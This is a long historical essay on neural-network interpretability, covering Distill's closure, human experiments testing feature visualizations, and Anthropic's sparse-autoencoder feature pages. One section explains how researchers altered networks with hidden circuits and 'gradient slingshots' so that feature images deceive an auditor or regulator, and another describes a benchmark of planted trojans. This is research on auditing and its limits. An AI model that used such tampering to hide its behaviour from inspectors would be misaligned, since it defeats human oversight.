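The closure does not appear to reflect a loss of interest in interfaces, although the group's best-known members soon turned to language models. In their statement, the editors still praised interactive articles and recommended self-publication, which Olah's next group practised on its own site, the Transformer Circuits Thread. They also kept the template free for anyone to use. The group's work on interfaces was at its height in August 2018, five months after *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* and before the activation atlas, yet the editors were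 already complaining about spending 20 to 80 hours on an article and about having to mentor and judge the same people. A change of interests may have made it easier to let the journal go, but that is a guess.

### Cheaper code

Better tools should help if effort and rare skills were the main obstacle, and Conlen built several. His Fidyll language generates a web article, slides, a video and a PDF from one source file. Three test articles needed 33 to 82% less code, not counting the text, than producing a single format in his earlier language. But he and his colleagues wrote those articles themselves, and he measured lines of code rather than hours of work. Authors still had to supply the custom graphics, which are usually the difficult part.

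Language models can now write the graphics as well. In *Evaluating Interactivity*, Wang, Wang and Wen (2026) had six models produce 2,497 interactive explanations of 127 computer science concepts, more than any volunteer journal could attempt. To evaluate the explanations automatically, they represented each page as a set of states and the actions that move between them, then compared this with an ideal version for the same concept. The best model, GPT-5 Mini, scored 79% on average. The others were even older or smaller, so the scores are weak evidence of what the strongest models of late 2026 can do.

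The human ratings are more informative. Six people trained in computer science rated a sample of 166 pages. On a normal mix of pages, the automatic score agreed fairly well with their ratings of interactivity, with a correlation of 0.73. On pages chosen for misleading strengths, such as an attractive design with weak interaction, the correlation fell to 0.21, which was not statistically significant. A vision model that judged screenshots did worse, at −0.02. An editor would need to catch attractive pages with little substance, and the problem resembles the one Adebayo and colleagues found with saliency maps.

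Wang and colleagues did not measure learning or the time an author saves, and there seems to be no published study of how much time coding agents save on an article like Goh's. Agents have very probably made the programming much faster, since a model can write two sliders and a plot in minutes. But Goh's figure works because he chose to split the error into components, and somebody still has to make such a choice or recognize a good one when a model proposes it. An author who leaves all the building to an agent may also miss gaps in their own understanding like those Goh discovered by doing the building himself.

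### VISxAI and self-publication

The editors suggested two outlets for future work. One was VISxAI, a workshop where Olah had given a keynote in 2019. It began in 2018, while Distill was still publishing. VISxAI (2023) invited "explainables", which could be articles in Distill's style, pages written in Conlen's Idyll language or interactive notebooks. The programme of IEEE VIS, the visualization conference that hosts the workshop, lists the ninth edition for 9 November 2026. The workshop still focuses on interactive explanations, and Hohman is one of the organizers.

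The workshop gives authors an audience, a deadline and a formal place to submit. But it lasts one afternoon a year, and its articles may reach fewer people than Distill's did. The article on dimensionality reduction in Conlen's study, a 2018 VISxAI submission, drew about 7,000 visits over several weeks, including those from Twitter and Reddit. Distill told prospective authors to expect tens of thousands of readers.

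The other suggestion was that authors publish on their own websites. David Ha and his collaborators had already done this with their article on world models, using Distill's template and free hosting. A separate site also gives authors from several institutions a neutral place to publish, which had been one of the journal's attractions. But they have to find their own reviewers and readers, which is easier for people who are already well known.

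Neither option provides the behind-the-scenes feedback and mentoring that the editors considered Distill's largest function. Goh could publish his article today without a journal, and an agent could help him program it, but he would still have to find someone like Carter to tell him that his figures needed redesigning.

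## 2020 to 2024: Experiments on whether feature images help people

While Distill was still publishing, researchers outside the group began to measure whether feature images help people understand a network. The Distill researchers had mostly judged the images by working with them. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, describe their experiment as the first quantitative assessment of such images. They showed people feature images from AlexNet and asked whether each looked like a familiar object. People said yes 71.2% of the time for the output layer, where each unit stands for a category, but few units in the hidden layers had interpretable images.

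Even a unit with a recognizable image did not necessarily respond reliably to one kind of thing. The photographs that strongly excited one unit suggested that it detected monarch butterflies, but other photographs of monarchs produced activations across its whole range, and 72 of them did not activate it at all. A recognizable image therefore does not necessarily help people predict what the unit will do.

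### One trial

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) directly tested whether feature images help people predict which photographs activate a channel, using InceptionV1 and the 2017 method. For a channel that responds to black and yellow stripes, for example, a participant might see nine images generated to excite the channel on one side of the screen and nine generated to do the opposite on the other. Between them are two photographs, perhaps a wasp and a bowl of soup, one drawn from the photographs that activate the channel most and the other from those that activate it least.

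The participant has to pick the photograph that excites the channel. They click a number under their choice, from 1 for "not confident" to 3 for "very confident", and the screen then shows the right answer. Someone who guesses will be right half the time. In other trials, the participant sees dataset examples instead of the generated images, or no reference images at all.

Ten people took part in the first experiment. They chose correctly in 82% of trials with feature images and 92% with dataset examples. When shown neither, they did little better than chance. The researchers had included the dataset examples only as a baseline and were surprised that they helped more than the feature images. With dataset examples, people also answered about 3.7 seconds faster and were more often very confident when they were right.

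A second experiment, with 23 people, varied the number of reference images. With one strongly activating image, people answered correctly 73% of the time when it was a photograph and about 65% when it was a feature image. With nine images from each end of the activation range, they answered correctly 91% of the time with photographs and 72% with feature images. Extra photographs evidently helped much more than extra feature images.

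The test favours photographs to some extent, because a participant can match one photograph to others by general appearance. Borowski and colleagues reasonably answer that people want to know how a network treats ordinary photographs. They also made the task as easy as they could by taking both photographs from the extremes, so 82% is closer to an upper limit than to a typical result. They could not always explain the successes, and they report that they were often surprised that participants had found the right photograph.

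### Hiding part of a photograph

Asking people to match whole photographs is a weak test of the 2017 claim that optimized images isolate what makes a neuron fire. Someone who thinks a neuron responds to a branch, when it responds to a bird, will still choose the photograph containing both. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021), Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues therefore asked people to predict how changing an image would affect a neuron's activation.

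The experimenters took a photograph that strongly excites a channel of InceptionV1 and made two copies, each with a 90-by-90-pixel square covered in a plain colour. In one copy the square is where it reduces the channel's activation most, and in the other it is where it reduces the activation least. The participant sees nine reference images and has to choose the copy that excites the channel more. For example, a participant who can tell from the reference images that the channel responds to a dog's eye should reject the copy in which the square hides the eye. Guessing would again be right 50% of the time.

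The researchers recruited participants online and analysed 50 for each kind of reference image. The table puts their results next to those of 2020:

| Experiment | Feature images | Dataset examples | No images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a photograph, 10 people | 82% | 92% | Near 50% |
| Choosing a photograph, 23 people, nine images from each end | 72% | 91% | Not tested |
| Predicting an occlusion, 50 people per condition | About 67% | 66–67% | 60% |

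Feature images helped by only about seven percentage points in the occlusion task, and dataset examples helped just as much. Most of the score came from what participants could see in the two partly covered photographs. Always choosing the copy in which the main object remains visible gets about 63%, as does always choosing the copy whose square hides the plainer area.

Each figure has an uncertainty of three to five points, so the experiment could have missed a small advantage for either kind of image. A fixed square is also a crude way to isolate a cause. But if optimized images isolated causes as well as the 2017 article suggested, they should have done clearly better on this task.

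The occlusion task became a standard way of testing new methods. Fel and colleagues used it to test MACO. According to *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), they compared MACO's images only with images made with the 2017 recipe and with no images, so they did not test whether MACO's images help more than photographs. Görgün and colleagues also asked people to predict the effects of occlusions when they evaluated VITAL.

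### Experts and mixed displays

A defender of feature images could object that nobody was supposed to use them this way. The Distill researchers recommended looking at dataset examples as well, and *Curve Detectors* calls reading feature images something of a skill. The experiments provide evidence on both points.

Zimmermann and colleagues included a mixed condition in the 2021 study, with five photographs and four feature images. People did not do better with the mixture than with either kind of image alone. This is fairly good evidence against the idea that each kind supplies what the other lacks, though only for people who looked at the images for a few seconds and then predicted the effect of an occlusion.

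Borowski and colleagues found no significant difference between lay people and participants who knew feature visualization or had at least worked with convolutional networks. Both groups did better with photographs. In the occlusion study, the two lead researchers took the test themselves and scored only one to six points higher than the online participants. Familiarity with the method therefore seems to make little difference on these tasks. However, none of these experts had studied one family of neurons for months, as Cammarata had, or could look up the neuron's weights and neighbours, so the experiments did not test whether that kind of expertise helps.

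The choice of channels seems to matter less than critics had feared. The neuroscientist Nikolaus Kriegeskorte had suspected that the attractive examples in publications were exceptions. Borowski and colleagues compared randomly chosen channels with channels hand-picked for being interpretable, most of them taken from the appendix to *Feature Visualization*. People did slightly better on the hand-picked channels, but the difference was not significant.

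### Nine networks

These earlier experiments all studied InceptionV1. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, repeated the photograph-choosing task on nine networks, ranging from InceptionV1, with 6.8 million weights, to one with 89 million. Some were trained on about a million images and others on 400 million. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 answers about 767 units, and about 76,000 of those passed the quality checks.

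With dataset examples, people chose correctly about 80% of the time for every network. No network was easier to interpret than InceptionV1, and the newest designs were slightly harder. Feature images helped less than dataset examples for every network tested with both. The researchers didn't test feature images for vision transformers because they knew of no sound way to generate them. For the other networks, they adjusted the number of steps and the strength of the diversity term, but the rest of the method had been developed around InceptionV1. The method may therefore account for some of the decline on other networks.

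The most damaging result came from a small change to the task. For two versions of ResNet-50, the researchers chose the two photographs from slightly inside the ends of the unit's range, using, for example, one at the 99th percentile of activation instead of the strongest in ImageNet. Accuracy fell sharply with dataset examples and almost to chance with feature images. People seem to have learned about the unit's most extreme responses from the feature images, but very little about its merely strong responses, which are much more common. The result might be less severe for InceptionV1, a different network.

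### Networks altered to mislead

These studies measured what people learn from feature images of ordinary networks. In *Don't trust your eyes* (2023), Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues asked whether someone could change a network's feature images without changing how it handles photographs. Their example is a company that wants to hide part of a model's behaviour from a regulator who inspects the model with feature visualization.

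One of their methods adds a small circuit to InceptionV1. Take an output unit F that responds to feathers and another, D, that responds to doughnuts. The attacker trains a separate classifier, E, which outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for a generated image. This is easy, because optimization starts from noise and never produces anything that looks much like a photograph. The attacker then replaces the feather unit with a new unit A. In simplified form:

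B = ReLU(D − kE)

C = ReLU(F − k(1 − E))

A = B + C

Here k is a large number, so E decides which of B and C can be active. With k = 100 and invented activations, the circuit behaves like this:

| Input | E | D | F | B | C | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a feather | 1 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Photograph of a doughnut | 1 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Generated image with feather shapes | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
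| Generated image with doughnut shapes | 0 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 8 |

Researchers built a circuit that makes a unit's feature image misleading. The unit detects feathers in photographs, but during feature visualization only doughnut shapes raise its activation, so following the gradient produces an image of a doughnut. By copying the circuit, the researchers shuffled the feature images of the entire output layer. They also made units display the Mona Lisa by replacing the circuit's doughnut detector with a unit whose weights contained the painting. The network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%, because the unit that distinguishes photographs from visualization images was right 99.5% of the time.

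Their other method needs no classifier. It works because an optimized image can excite a unit far more than any photograph does. The researchers added hidden units to a layer of ResNet-50, with thresholds set so high that no photograph in the training set activated them. Feature visualization pushes activations past these thresholds, and the hidden units then determine the picture. All 512 units in the layer ended up with nearly the same feature image, and the network's accuracy did not change.

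In *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots*, Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues (2024) achieve a similar effect by training the network further, without adding a circuit that an inspector might notice. In one test, they made the feature visualization of a ResNet-50's "wolf spider" unit resemble a Dalmatian.

Tampering matters little to a researcher studying an honestly trained network, but it is a problem for anyone using feature images to audit a model that somebody else has trained. Geirhos and colleagues agree that the scenario may rarely be plausible and present it mainly as a proof of concept. Dataset examples would expose the simplest version of the trick, since the altered unit's top photographs would still show feathers. But an auditor could not rely on dataset examples either. Geirhos and colleagues cite work by Nanfack and others, who altered networks so that different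 photographs ranked highest while the feature images stayed the same.

### The same question for an unaltered network

In the altered network, generated images and photographs take different routes to the same unit. Geirhos and colleagues checked whether something similar happens in ordinary InceptionV1. They generated ten feature images for the output unit of each of ten randomly chosen categories, then measured how closely the pattern of activations in each layer resembled the pattern for photographs of the same category. On their scale, 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same category, such as two cats, and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different categories, such as a cat and an aeroplane.

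The feature images scored close to 0 through about the first two thirds of the network, where a generated cat resembled real cats no more than a photograph of a pizza did. The similarity rose only in the last third. The researchers repeated the comparison with photographs from two other collections, one of which contained none of the ImageNet categories. Photographs of the same category in these collections still resembled one another much more than the feature images resembled photographs, so unfamiliarity alone does not seem to explain the result.

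Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualization does not explain how networks process natural images, which goes somewhat further than their evidence. They tested only output units, whereas most of the Distill work visualizes channels inside the network. Their measure also compares whole layers, with up to 800,000 activations. A generated image could activate the few detectors that matter for recognizing a cat while differing from a photograph in nearly everything else, including background objects such as a sofa. However, the 2017 article describes the middle layers as detecting parts of objects, and an image that isolates the distinguishing features of cats ought to share more of those parts with real cats than with pizzas.

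### What a maximum can guarantee

The third part of *Don't trust your eyes* is a mathematical analysis that treats a unit as a function f that turns an image x into an activation. At best, feature visualization finds the images with the highest and lowest activations. Geirhos and colleagues ask what those images reveal about f(x) for some other image.

Suppose there is only one input, a number between 0 and 1, and consider

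f(x) = x²⁰ and g(x) = 1 − (1 − x)²⁰.

The functions f and g are both lowest at x = 0, where they equal 0, and highest at x = 1, where they equal 1, so perfect feature visualization would give identical results for the two. But at x = 0.5, f is about one millionth and g is almost 1. Someone who knows only the extremes has no better guess for the value there than 0.5, which is wrong by about half the range for both functions.

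The theorem extends this problem to every unit and every method of interpreting the two images. There is always another possible unit with the same images for which the person's prediction will be wrong by at least half the range. The person cannot even be sure whether an activation is nearer the maximum or the minimum. It does not help to know that the function is a trained neural network, or that it always rises with its inputs, as f and g both do. Among the cases the researchers considered, full guarantees exist only for constant functions and for straight lines with a single input. The argument also applies to dataset examples, because knowing a function's five or ten highest points does not determine the rest of the function.

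Geirhos and colleagues explain that the theorem is compatible with people being right 82% of the time because it concerns guarantees. A person's reading may suit a particular unit, but the person cannot tell from the feature image whether it does. They leave open whether ordinary training tends to produce units that people read correctly. In a preliminary analysis of 84 units of InceptionV1, they found that people did better on units for which the optimizer's path began in a straighter line, with an absolute correlation of 0.36. Experiments are therefore needed to determine how often feature images mislead in practice, and the near-chance results at the 99th percentile suggest that they do so quite often for some networks.

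### Replacing the participants

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel estimated that testing all of InceptionV1's roughly 7,000 units with human participants would take over 200,000 answers and cost about $25,000. They released their data so that others could build an automatic substitute. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues, 2023) proposed an early version, called in-silico psychophysics.

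Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, gave the photograph-choosing task to a program. It uses DreamSim, a model trained to judge how similar two images look to people. For each of the two photographs q in the middle of the screen, it calculates

Δ(q) = average similarity to the strongly activating images − average similarity to the weakly activating ones.

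If q₁ is the right answer and q₂ the wrong one, the program's probability of choosing correctly is

p = σ(α · [Δ(q₁) − Δ(q₂)]),

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and α is a constant fitted to a small part of the human data. Suppose the right photograph has a similarity of 0.6 to the strong images and 0.3 to the weak ones, and the wrong photograph has 0.35 and 0.4. The values of Δ are 0.3 and −0.05, so p is above one half and the program favours the right photograph. The average of p over 20 such tasks is the unit's Machine Interpretability Score.

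The score predicts human accuracy well. Across individual units, the correlation between the two was 0.80, close to the maximum of about 0.82 that even a perfect score could reach with so few answers per unit. In a stronger test, the researchers used the program to pick the 42 easiest and 42 hardest untested units in each of two networks, and 236 people then found them easy or hard as predicted.

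The program then scored more than 70 million units in 835 networks, which would have cost over a billion dollars with human participants. InceptionV1 scored as the most interpretable network, which supports the Distill authors' impression that its neurons were unusually meaningful. More accurate networks tended to score lower, with a correlation of roughly −0.5. In an exploratory comparison, the features of two kinds of sparse autoencoder scored no better overall than the layer's original units.

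Most of these scores come from dataset examples, so they provide little evidence about feature images. A high score also shows only that the photographs that most activate a unit look alike. When the researchers followed a ResNet-50 through training, it scored above chance before training began, apparently because many of its random units responded to colour. The score peaked after the first pass through the training data and declined as the network became more accurate. People can easily recognize that a unit responds to blue, but this explains little of what a good classifier does.

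### Pointing, describing and finding faults

Another objection to all the two-choice tasks is that researchers use feature images to come up with hypotheses, which they then test by other means, rather than to choose between two photographs. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026), Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues also showed that the photograph-choosing task does not fully measure what it seems to. They replaced the strongly activating photographs with ones from the middle of the unit's range, which reveal almost nothing about the unit. People should then have been right half the time, but they were right 60.0% of the time for a ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer.

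This is because the weakly activating photographs were still on the screen. If these show corn and one of the two choices also shows corn, a participant can pick the other without knowing what activates the unit. Colin and colleagues found that correcting for this reversed the order of the two networks in the 2023 results. The automatic score may have the same weakness, since its formula also rewards a photograph for not resembling the weakly activating ones. But the shortcut does not account for the main finding of 2020, because photographs beat feature images even when participants saw no weakly activating images.

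Colin and colleagues designed two tasks without this shortcut. In one, people see a new photograph and click where they think a feature is active. In the other, they describe the feature in their own words, and a model checks how well the description fits parts of the photographs that activate the feature. The researchers used sparse autoencoders to extract features from six vision transformers, and analysed about 13,400 answers from 377 people. In the pointing task, where a chance score is 50, people scored 86 for a network trained in the usual way on labelled images and between 71 and 80 for four general-purpose models of similar size.

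Average confidence in the written descriptions was highest for DINOv2, the model with the lowest score for pointing. People can evidently feel that they understand a feature when they do not, much as Kim and colleagues had found with saliency maps. Participants saw a MACO feature image, nine photographs and nine heatmaps together before answering, so the study measures how well people understand features from the full display but cannot show what the feature image added.

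Writing a description of a feature is closer to forming a hypothesis, but descriptions take time to test. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) includes a study in which 21 people described two features from photographs, one for bare branches and one for water, and then predicted how active each would be in different parts of new images. The task took 25 minutes on average. The researchers used a program to do the same task at scale.

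*Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023) comes closest to testing discovery. Its benchmark uses networks with 12 planted faults, called trojans, each of which makes the network misbehave when a particular trigger appears. Methods like feature visualization have to generate an image that reveals the trigger to a person who does not know it. Saliency methods have an easier task, because they highlight a trigger already present in the image. The researchers concluded that the generated images "do more with less" but leave much room for improvement. A planted fault has a known answer, so the tools can be scored, but someone exploring an ordinary network has no such answer to look for. None of these experiments compares how many correct hypotheses researchers reach with and without feature images, although the Distill group used such images to find the baseball patches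 and the high-low frequency detectors.

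## 2021 to 2024: Language models and the turn away from interfaces

By 2021, some of the researchers who had developed feature images were turning from photographs to text. Olah left OpenAI in December 2020 and, with several colleagues, helped start Anthropic, a company that works on large language models and their safety. Carter later joined him there. In a 2021 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, Olah said the largest circuit his group had carefully understood had about 50,000 weights. The largest language models already had hundreds of billions of weights.

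In December 2021, less than six months after Distill stopped taking submissions, the new group began publishing on its own site, the Transformer Circuits Thread. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) named the Distill work on circuits as their predecessor in the site's first article, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. They hoped that reverse-engineering language models would help explain current safety problems and anticipate those of future models.

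### Words at both ends

The models they studied, called transformers, predict what comes next in a text. A transformer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. Attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, while MLP layers, which consist of neurons, process each token separately. Every layer adds its result to a running total called the residual stream. The last step turns this total into a score, called a logit, for each token that could come next.

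The residual stream has no equivalent of InceptionV1's channels. A layer reads the stream x by multiplying it by a matrix W. If someone rotated the whole stream with a matrix R and replaced W with WR⁻¹, the layer would compute

(WR⁻¹)(Rx) = Wx,

exactly as before. The single coordinates of the stream therefore have no special meaning, and a gallery with one picture per coordinate would be pointless. In InceptionV1, ReLU acts on each channel separately, which gives a researcher some reason to look at channels one at a time.

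Elhage and colleagues began with models that had at most two layers and no MLP layers. In a one-layer model, they could multiply the weights along each path from the input to the output and write the results as tables of words. An entry might show that an earlier "keep" followed by a current "in" makes "mind" more likely as the next word. Readers can understand such a table without feature images because its entries connect words rather than numbered channels.

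The group found what it called induction heads in two-layer models. If "Ms Okafor" appears in a text and "Ms" appears again later, an induction head attends to the token that followed the earlier "Ms" and makes that token more likely to come next. A display can show this by highlighting the token the head attends to. The group had much less success with MLP layers and described this as a major weakness of the work. To explain the neurons in those layers, it still needed a way to show what each one detects.

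### Why not generate a text?

Feature visualization changes an image in small steps, each of which gives another valid image. Text can't be changed this gradually because it is made of discrete tokens. A researcher can follow the gradient through the vectors that represent tokens, but the search will usually end at a vector that matches no token.

Rounding to the nearest token does not solve the problem. Suppose two words have the coordinates (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a unit's activation is 4xy. On the circle through both words, the activation peaks at 2 halfway between them, at (0.71, 0.71), but it is 0 at either word. Trying every possible text is also impractical, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ texts of ten tokens. Methods that swap one token at a time can find strings that activate a unit, but these strings often make no sense.

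Listing the words that activate a unit is simpler, but the list leaves out context, which may be the only thing that distinguishes one feature from another. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) found more than a hundred features in one small model that respond mainly to the word "the". Two of them would have nearly identical lists of activating words, although one responds to "the" in mathematical writing, where words like "denominator" may follow, and the other in writing about machine learning, where "dataset" or "classifier" is more likely.

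A picture of a floppy ear shows its shape, texture and surroundings at a glance. The closest substitute in text is a set of dataset examples, which are real passages with the active tokens highlighted. These keep the context, but people have to read them one by one and work out what they have in common.

### Learning a dictionary

Bricken and colleagues studied a transformer with one MLP layer of 512 neurons. One neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text, so even good examples would not have led to a sensible label. They suspected superposition was the cause, and trained a sparse autoencoder to find units that were easier to interpret.

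A sparse autoencoder rewrites the layer's activations x as a sum of directions:

x ≈ b + Σ fᵢ dᵢ, with every fᵢ at least 0.

Here dᵢ is the direction of feature i, fᵢ is the strength of that feature on the current token, and b is a constant. If x̂ is the value of the sum, training minimizes

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ.

The first part penalizes errors in the reconstruction, and the second penalizes the use of many features at once. Take a layer with two neurons and the activations (1, 1). Features in the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) can reproduce them with strengths of 1 and 1, which add up to 2. A single feature in the direction (0.71, 0.71) needs a strength of only 1.41. If the two neurons often fire together, the second part favors a feature for the combination.

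The neuron groups of 2018 were closely related to this method, but the Distill group had to compute new ones for every photograph. An autoencoder learns one dictionary for all texts, so what a person learns about a feature in one passage still applies in the next. Bricken and colleagues trained the dictionary they examined most closely, which had 4,096 features, on about eight billion sets of activations. Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, developed the same approach in parallel outside Anthropic.

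### The page for one feature

*Towards Monosemanticity* comes with an interface for looking up the features of 90 dictionaries. Brian Chen built it with support from Carter, who also managed the team. One of its pages describes feature A/1/3450, which responds to Arabic script. The main panels work as follows:

| Panel | What it contains | For the Arabic feature |
|---|---|---|
| Text examples | Passages from several levels of activation, with an orange background on active tokens | Arabic, Farsi and Urdu |
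| Effects on logits | Tokens that the feature makes more or less likely to come next | Arabic characters, and fragments the model uses to spell them, become more likely |
| Underlines | Tokens whose probability changes when the feature is removed | Blue (less likely) under Arabic script, red (more likely) under a full stop |

The examples cover the whole range of activation because Bricken and colleagues thought their earlier work had relied too much on the strongest examples. Many polysemantic neurons appear to have a single meaning if one looks only at those. Zimmermann and colleagues had found a similar weakness in feature images, which gave people little information about activations just below the maximum.

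The underlines come from a causal intervention in which the researchers run the model as far as the MLP layer, subtract fᵢdᵢ from its activations, and let the model continue. Much the same subtraction had made the CoinRun player blind to buzzsaws in 2020. With this intervention, the page shows both what activates a feature and what the feature does, whereas the Distill displays of 2018 had only a linear estimate of the effect. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes it as a great advantage that researchers can record every neuron in a network and silence or stimulate any of them.

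The researchers checked this interpretation of the feature with a separate score for how likely a token is to belong to Arabic script. Arabic-script tokens make up 0.13% of the training text but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active. That share rises from 25% where the feature is barely active to 98% where its activation exceeds 5. To judge how much the weak activations matter, the researchers weighted each activation by its size, as Cammarata and colleagues had done for curve detectors, and found that most of the total came from Arabic script.

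The feature also misses some Arabic. It did not fire on five examples of the prefix "al-", Arabic for "the", but another Arabic feature did. Readers can find such cases in a second interface, which shows all the features active on each token of 25 sample texts. Studying single neurons would not have revealed any of this, because the neuron whose activity most resembles the feature's responds to a mixture of languages, of which Arabic is a tiny part.

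Attractive examples could still come from patterns in the text rather than from anything the model had learned. To check this, Bricken and colleagues shuffled the model's weights and trained another dictionary on the result, a test similar to the sanity checks for saliency maps. Many of the new features responded to a single token, and the researchers could make little sense of the others. The original displays pass this test because they depend on what the model learned.

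### Labels written by another model

A person needs some time to read a page like this, and even a small dictionary has thousands of them. In 2023, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI proposed giving the job to a language model, and Bricken and colleagues adapted their method. They showed Claude, Anthropic's language model, examples of a feature's activations and asked it for an explanation. Claude then predicted the feature's activation on each token of new passages, using only the explanation and the passages themselves.

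The score is the rank correlation between the predicted and real activations for 540 tokens. A vague label such as "text" would give the same prediction for every token and score zero. Bills and colleagues had used a mixture of the strongest examples and random text. For a feature that rarely fires, this mostly tests whether the label separates strong activations from none. Bricken and colleagues took half of their examples from across the feature's range, which makes the test harder.

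Claude predicted the activations of features significantly better than those of neurons. In another test, it used explanations of features and neurons to decide which tokens each one makes more likely. It was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

Adam Jermyn, one of the researchers, also scored a random sample by hand without knowing which items were features and which were neurons. The median score was 12 out of 14 for features and 0 for neurons. He usually could not form a hypothesis about the neurons. This is good evidence that the features are easier to interpret than the neurons. But the only human judge was a member of the team, so the result doesn't show how well a newcomer would do.

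Machine-written labels replace pictures with words, which Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues had advised against in 2018. The advantage is that a program can test the words on new text, but Bricken and colleagues worried that "delegating the understanding of AI to AI may not be fully satisfying".

### Maps of millions of features

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applied three sparse autoencoders, with about 1, 4 and 34 million features, to a commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet. About 65% of the features in the largest never fired on a sample of ten million tokens, which left around 12 million. Spending ten seconds on each of these would take one person more than sixteen years of full-time work, compared with about 28 hours for the roughly 10,000 neurons of InceptionV1.

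The article therefore includes maps of small neighbourhoods, where the reader can explore the features most similar to a given one. The researchers measured similarity by the angle between the features' directions and used UMAP to draw the maps. Features for Alcatraz and the Presidio, two other places in San Francisco, are near the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. Features for Lake Tahoe and Yosemite are further away, and those for tourist destinations elsewhere, such as the Isle of Skye, are further still. The maps also combine features from dictionaries of different sizes. One "San Francisco" feature in the smallest dictionary corresponds to two in the middle one and eleven in the largest.

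UMAP can misplace points here, as it can in an activation atlas, but this matters less because each point is still a separate feature with its own examples, which the reader can open and check.

Instead, the researchers usually found features by giving the model a prompt about the subject they were interested in and looking at the most active features, or by keeping only the features active on several related prompts and inactive on unrelated ones. They wrote that machine-written labels made all these methods much more effective by giving each feature a kind of "variable name". Voss and colleagues had also compared feature images to variable names in 2021.

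As in image classifiers, the most active features are not always the ones that matter. Templeton and colleagues asked the model to complete a sentence about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. To answer "Sacramento", it has to get from the player to California. They removed the active features one at a time to measure their effects, then compared the results with two quicker rankings:

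| Ranking | Top ten features also in the top ten by measured effect |
|---|---|
| Strength of activation | 3 |
| Activation times gradient | 8 |

A feature for California had one of the five largest effects but was only the 97th most active. A display like the semantic dictionary, which sorts by activation, would have left it out. Activation times gradient, the rule behind the attribution displays of 2018, was a much better guide to which features had large effects. The researchers call the example somewhat cherry-picked, and they found nothing interesting when they applied the method to some other prompts.

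They also held features at artificial strengths, which they called clamping. When they set the bridge feature to ten times its highest recorded activation, Claude began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. When they set a feature for code errors to three times its maximum, the model reported an error in code that had none. Readers can understand these results without knowing what a feature image or a logit is. But these strengths never occur in normal use, so the outputs show what a feature can cause, much as an optimized image shows what can excite a neuron. Removing a feature is a better test of what it usually does.

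### Why the displays changed

The simplest explanation for the turn away from interfaces is the change from images to text. Elhage and colleagues wrote that many details of the transformer required a different approach from the work on InceptionV1, but they were referring to the architecture. Text is also discrete, which makes inputs hard to optimize. This may have pushed researchers away from optimized inputs, though this is an inference. The change to text explains well why researchers stopped making one kind of picture, but not why they would pay less attention to whether outsiders can use a display.

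The number of features is another reason, but it explains only the later part of the change. Templeton and colleagues said that their dictionaries were too large to inspect exhaustively and that exploring features at this scale was an unsolved problem. However, the models of 2021 were tiny, and the main dictionary of 2023 had fewer features than InceptionV1 has neurons. Dataset examples had already replaced feature images by then, so it seems more likely that scale led to search tools and machine-written labels.

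The audience for interpretability research also changed. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, describe two separate communities studying the internals of language models. Researchers in natural language processing had been doing this since about 2016 and had a popular workshop from 2018. The newcomers often came from outside that field, or from outside machine learning, and many believed that language models might threaten humanity's existence. Until mid-2023 they shared most of their work on forums such as LessWrong, in chat groups and at invitation-only workshops. The older community complained that the newcomers kept reinventing its methods.

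Researchers writing for colleagues on a forum plausibly had less reason to consider artists or font designers than Carter and Nielsen had in 2017, but this is an inference, since Saphra and Wiegreffe do not discuss interface design. An interest in safety was not new, however. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* had already proposed using its displays to judge a model's reasons. Olah also told 80,000 Hours that he found "microscope AI" a beautiful idea. It would help people understand the world better, but he thought it would be harder to achieve than other kinds of powerful AI and probably less competitive.

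Causal tests clearly influenced the feature pages. Bricken and colleagues said they wanted evidence that a feature affects the model's output, because an autoencoder might merely pick up patterns in the data. Templeton and colleagues likewise required an intervention on a feature to have a relevant effect. But such tests did not have to replace interfaces, since the baseball patches and the buzzsaw experiment had both started from one. The standard was also looser in practice. Saphra and Wiegreffe found that current work rarely mentions causality. They distinguish four meanings of "mechanistic interpretability", and only the narrowest requires a causal claim. The others cover any study of a model's internals, any work by the newer community, or the whole field of interpretability.

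The end of Distill probably mattered less than one might expect, because Olah had left for Anthropic about seven months earlier and his new group continued to publish web articles. The group presumably did lose the help of editors from outside the project. In *A Walkthrough of A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Nanda calls the paper he co-wrote "very long and dense and at times confusing", and offers a three-hour recording of himself reading it. The group had also released videos with the paper to help readers, and *Transformer Circuits*, a forum post announcing the paper, recommends them. An editor like Carter might have asked for a simpler article, though the Distill articles on circuits were not easy either.

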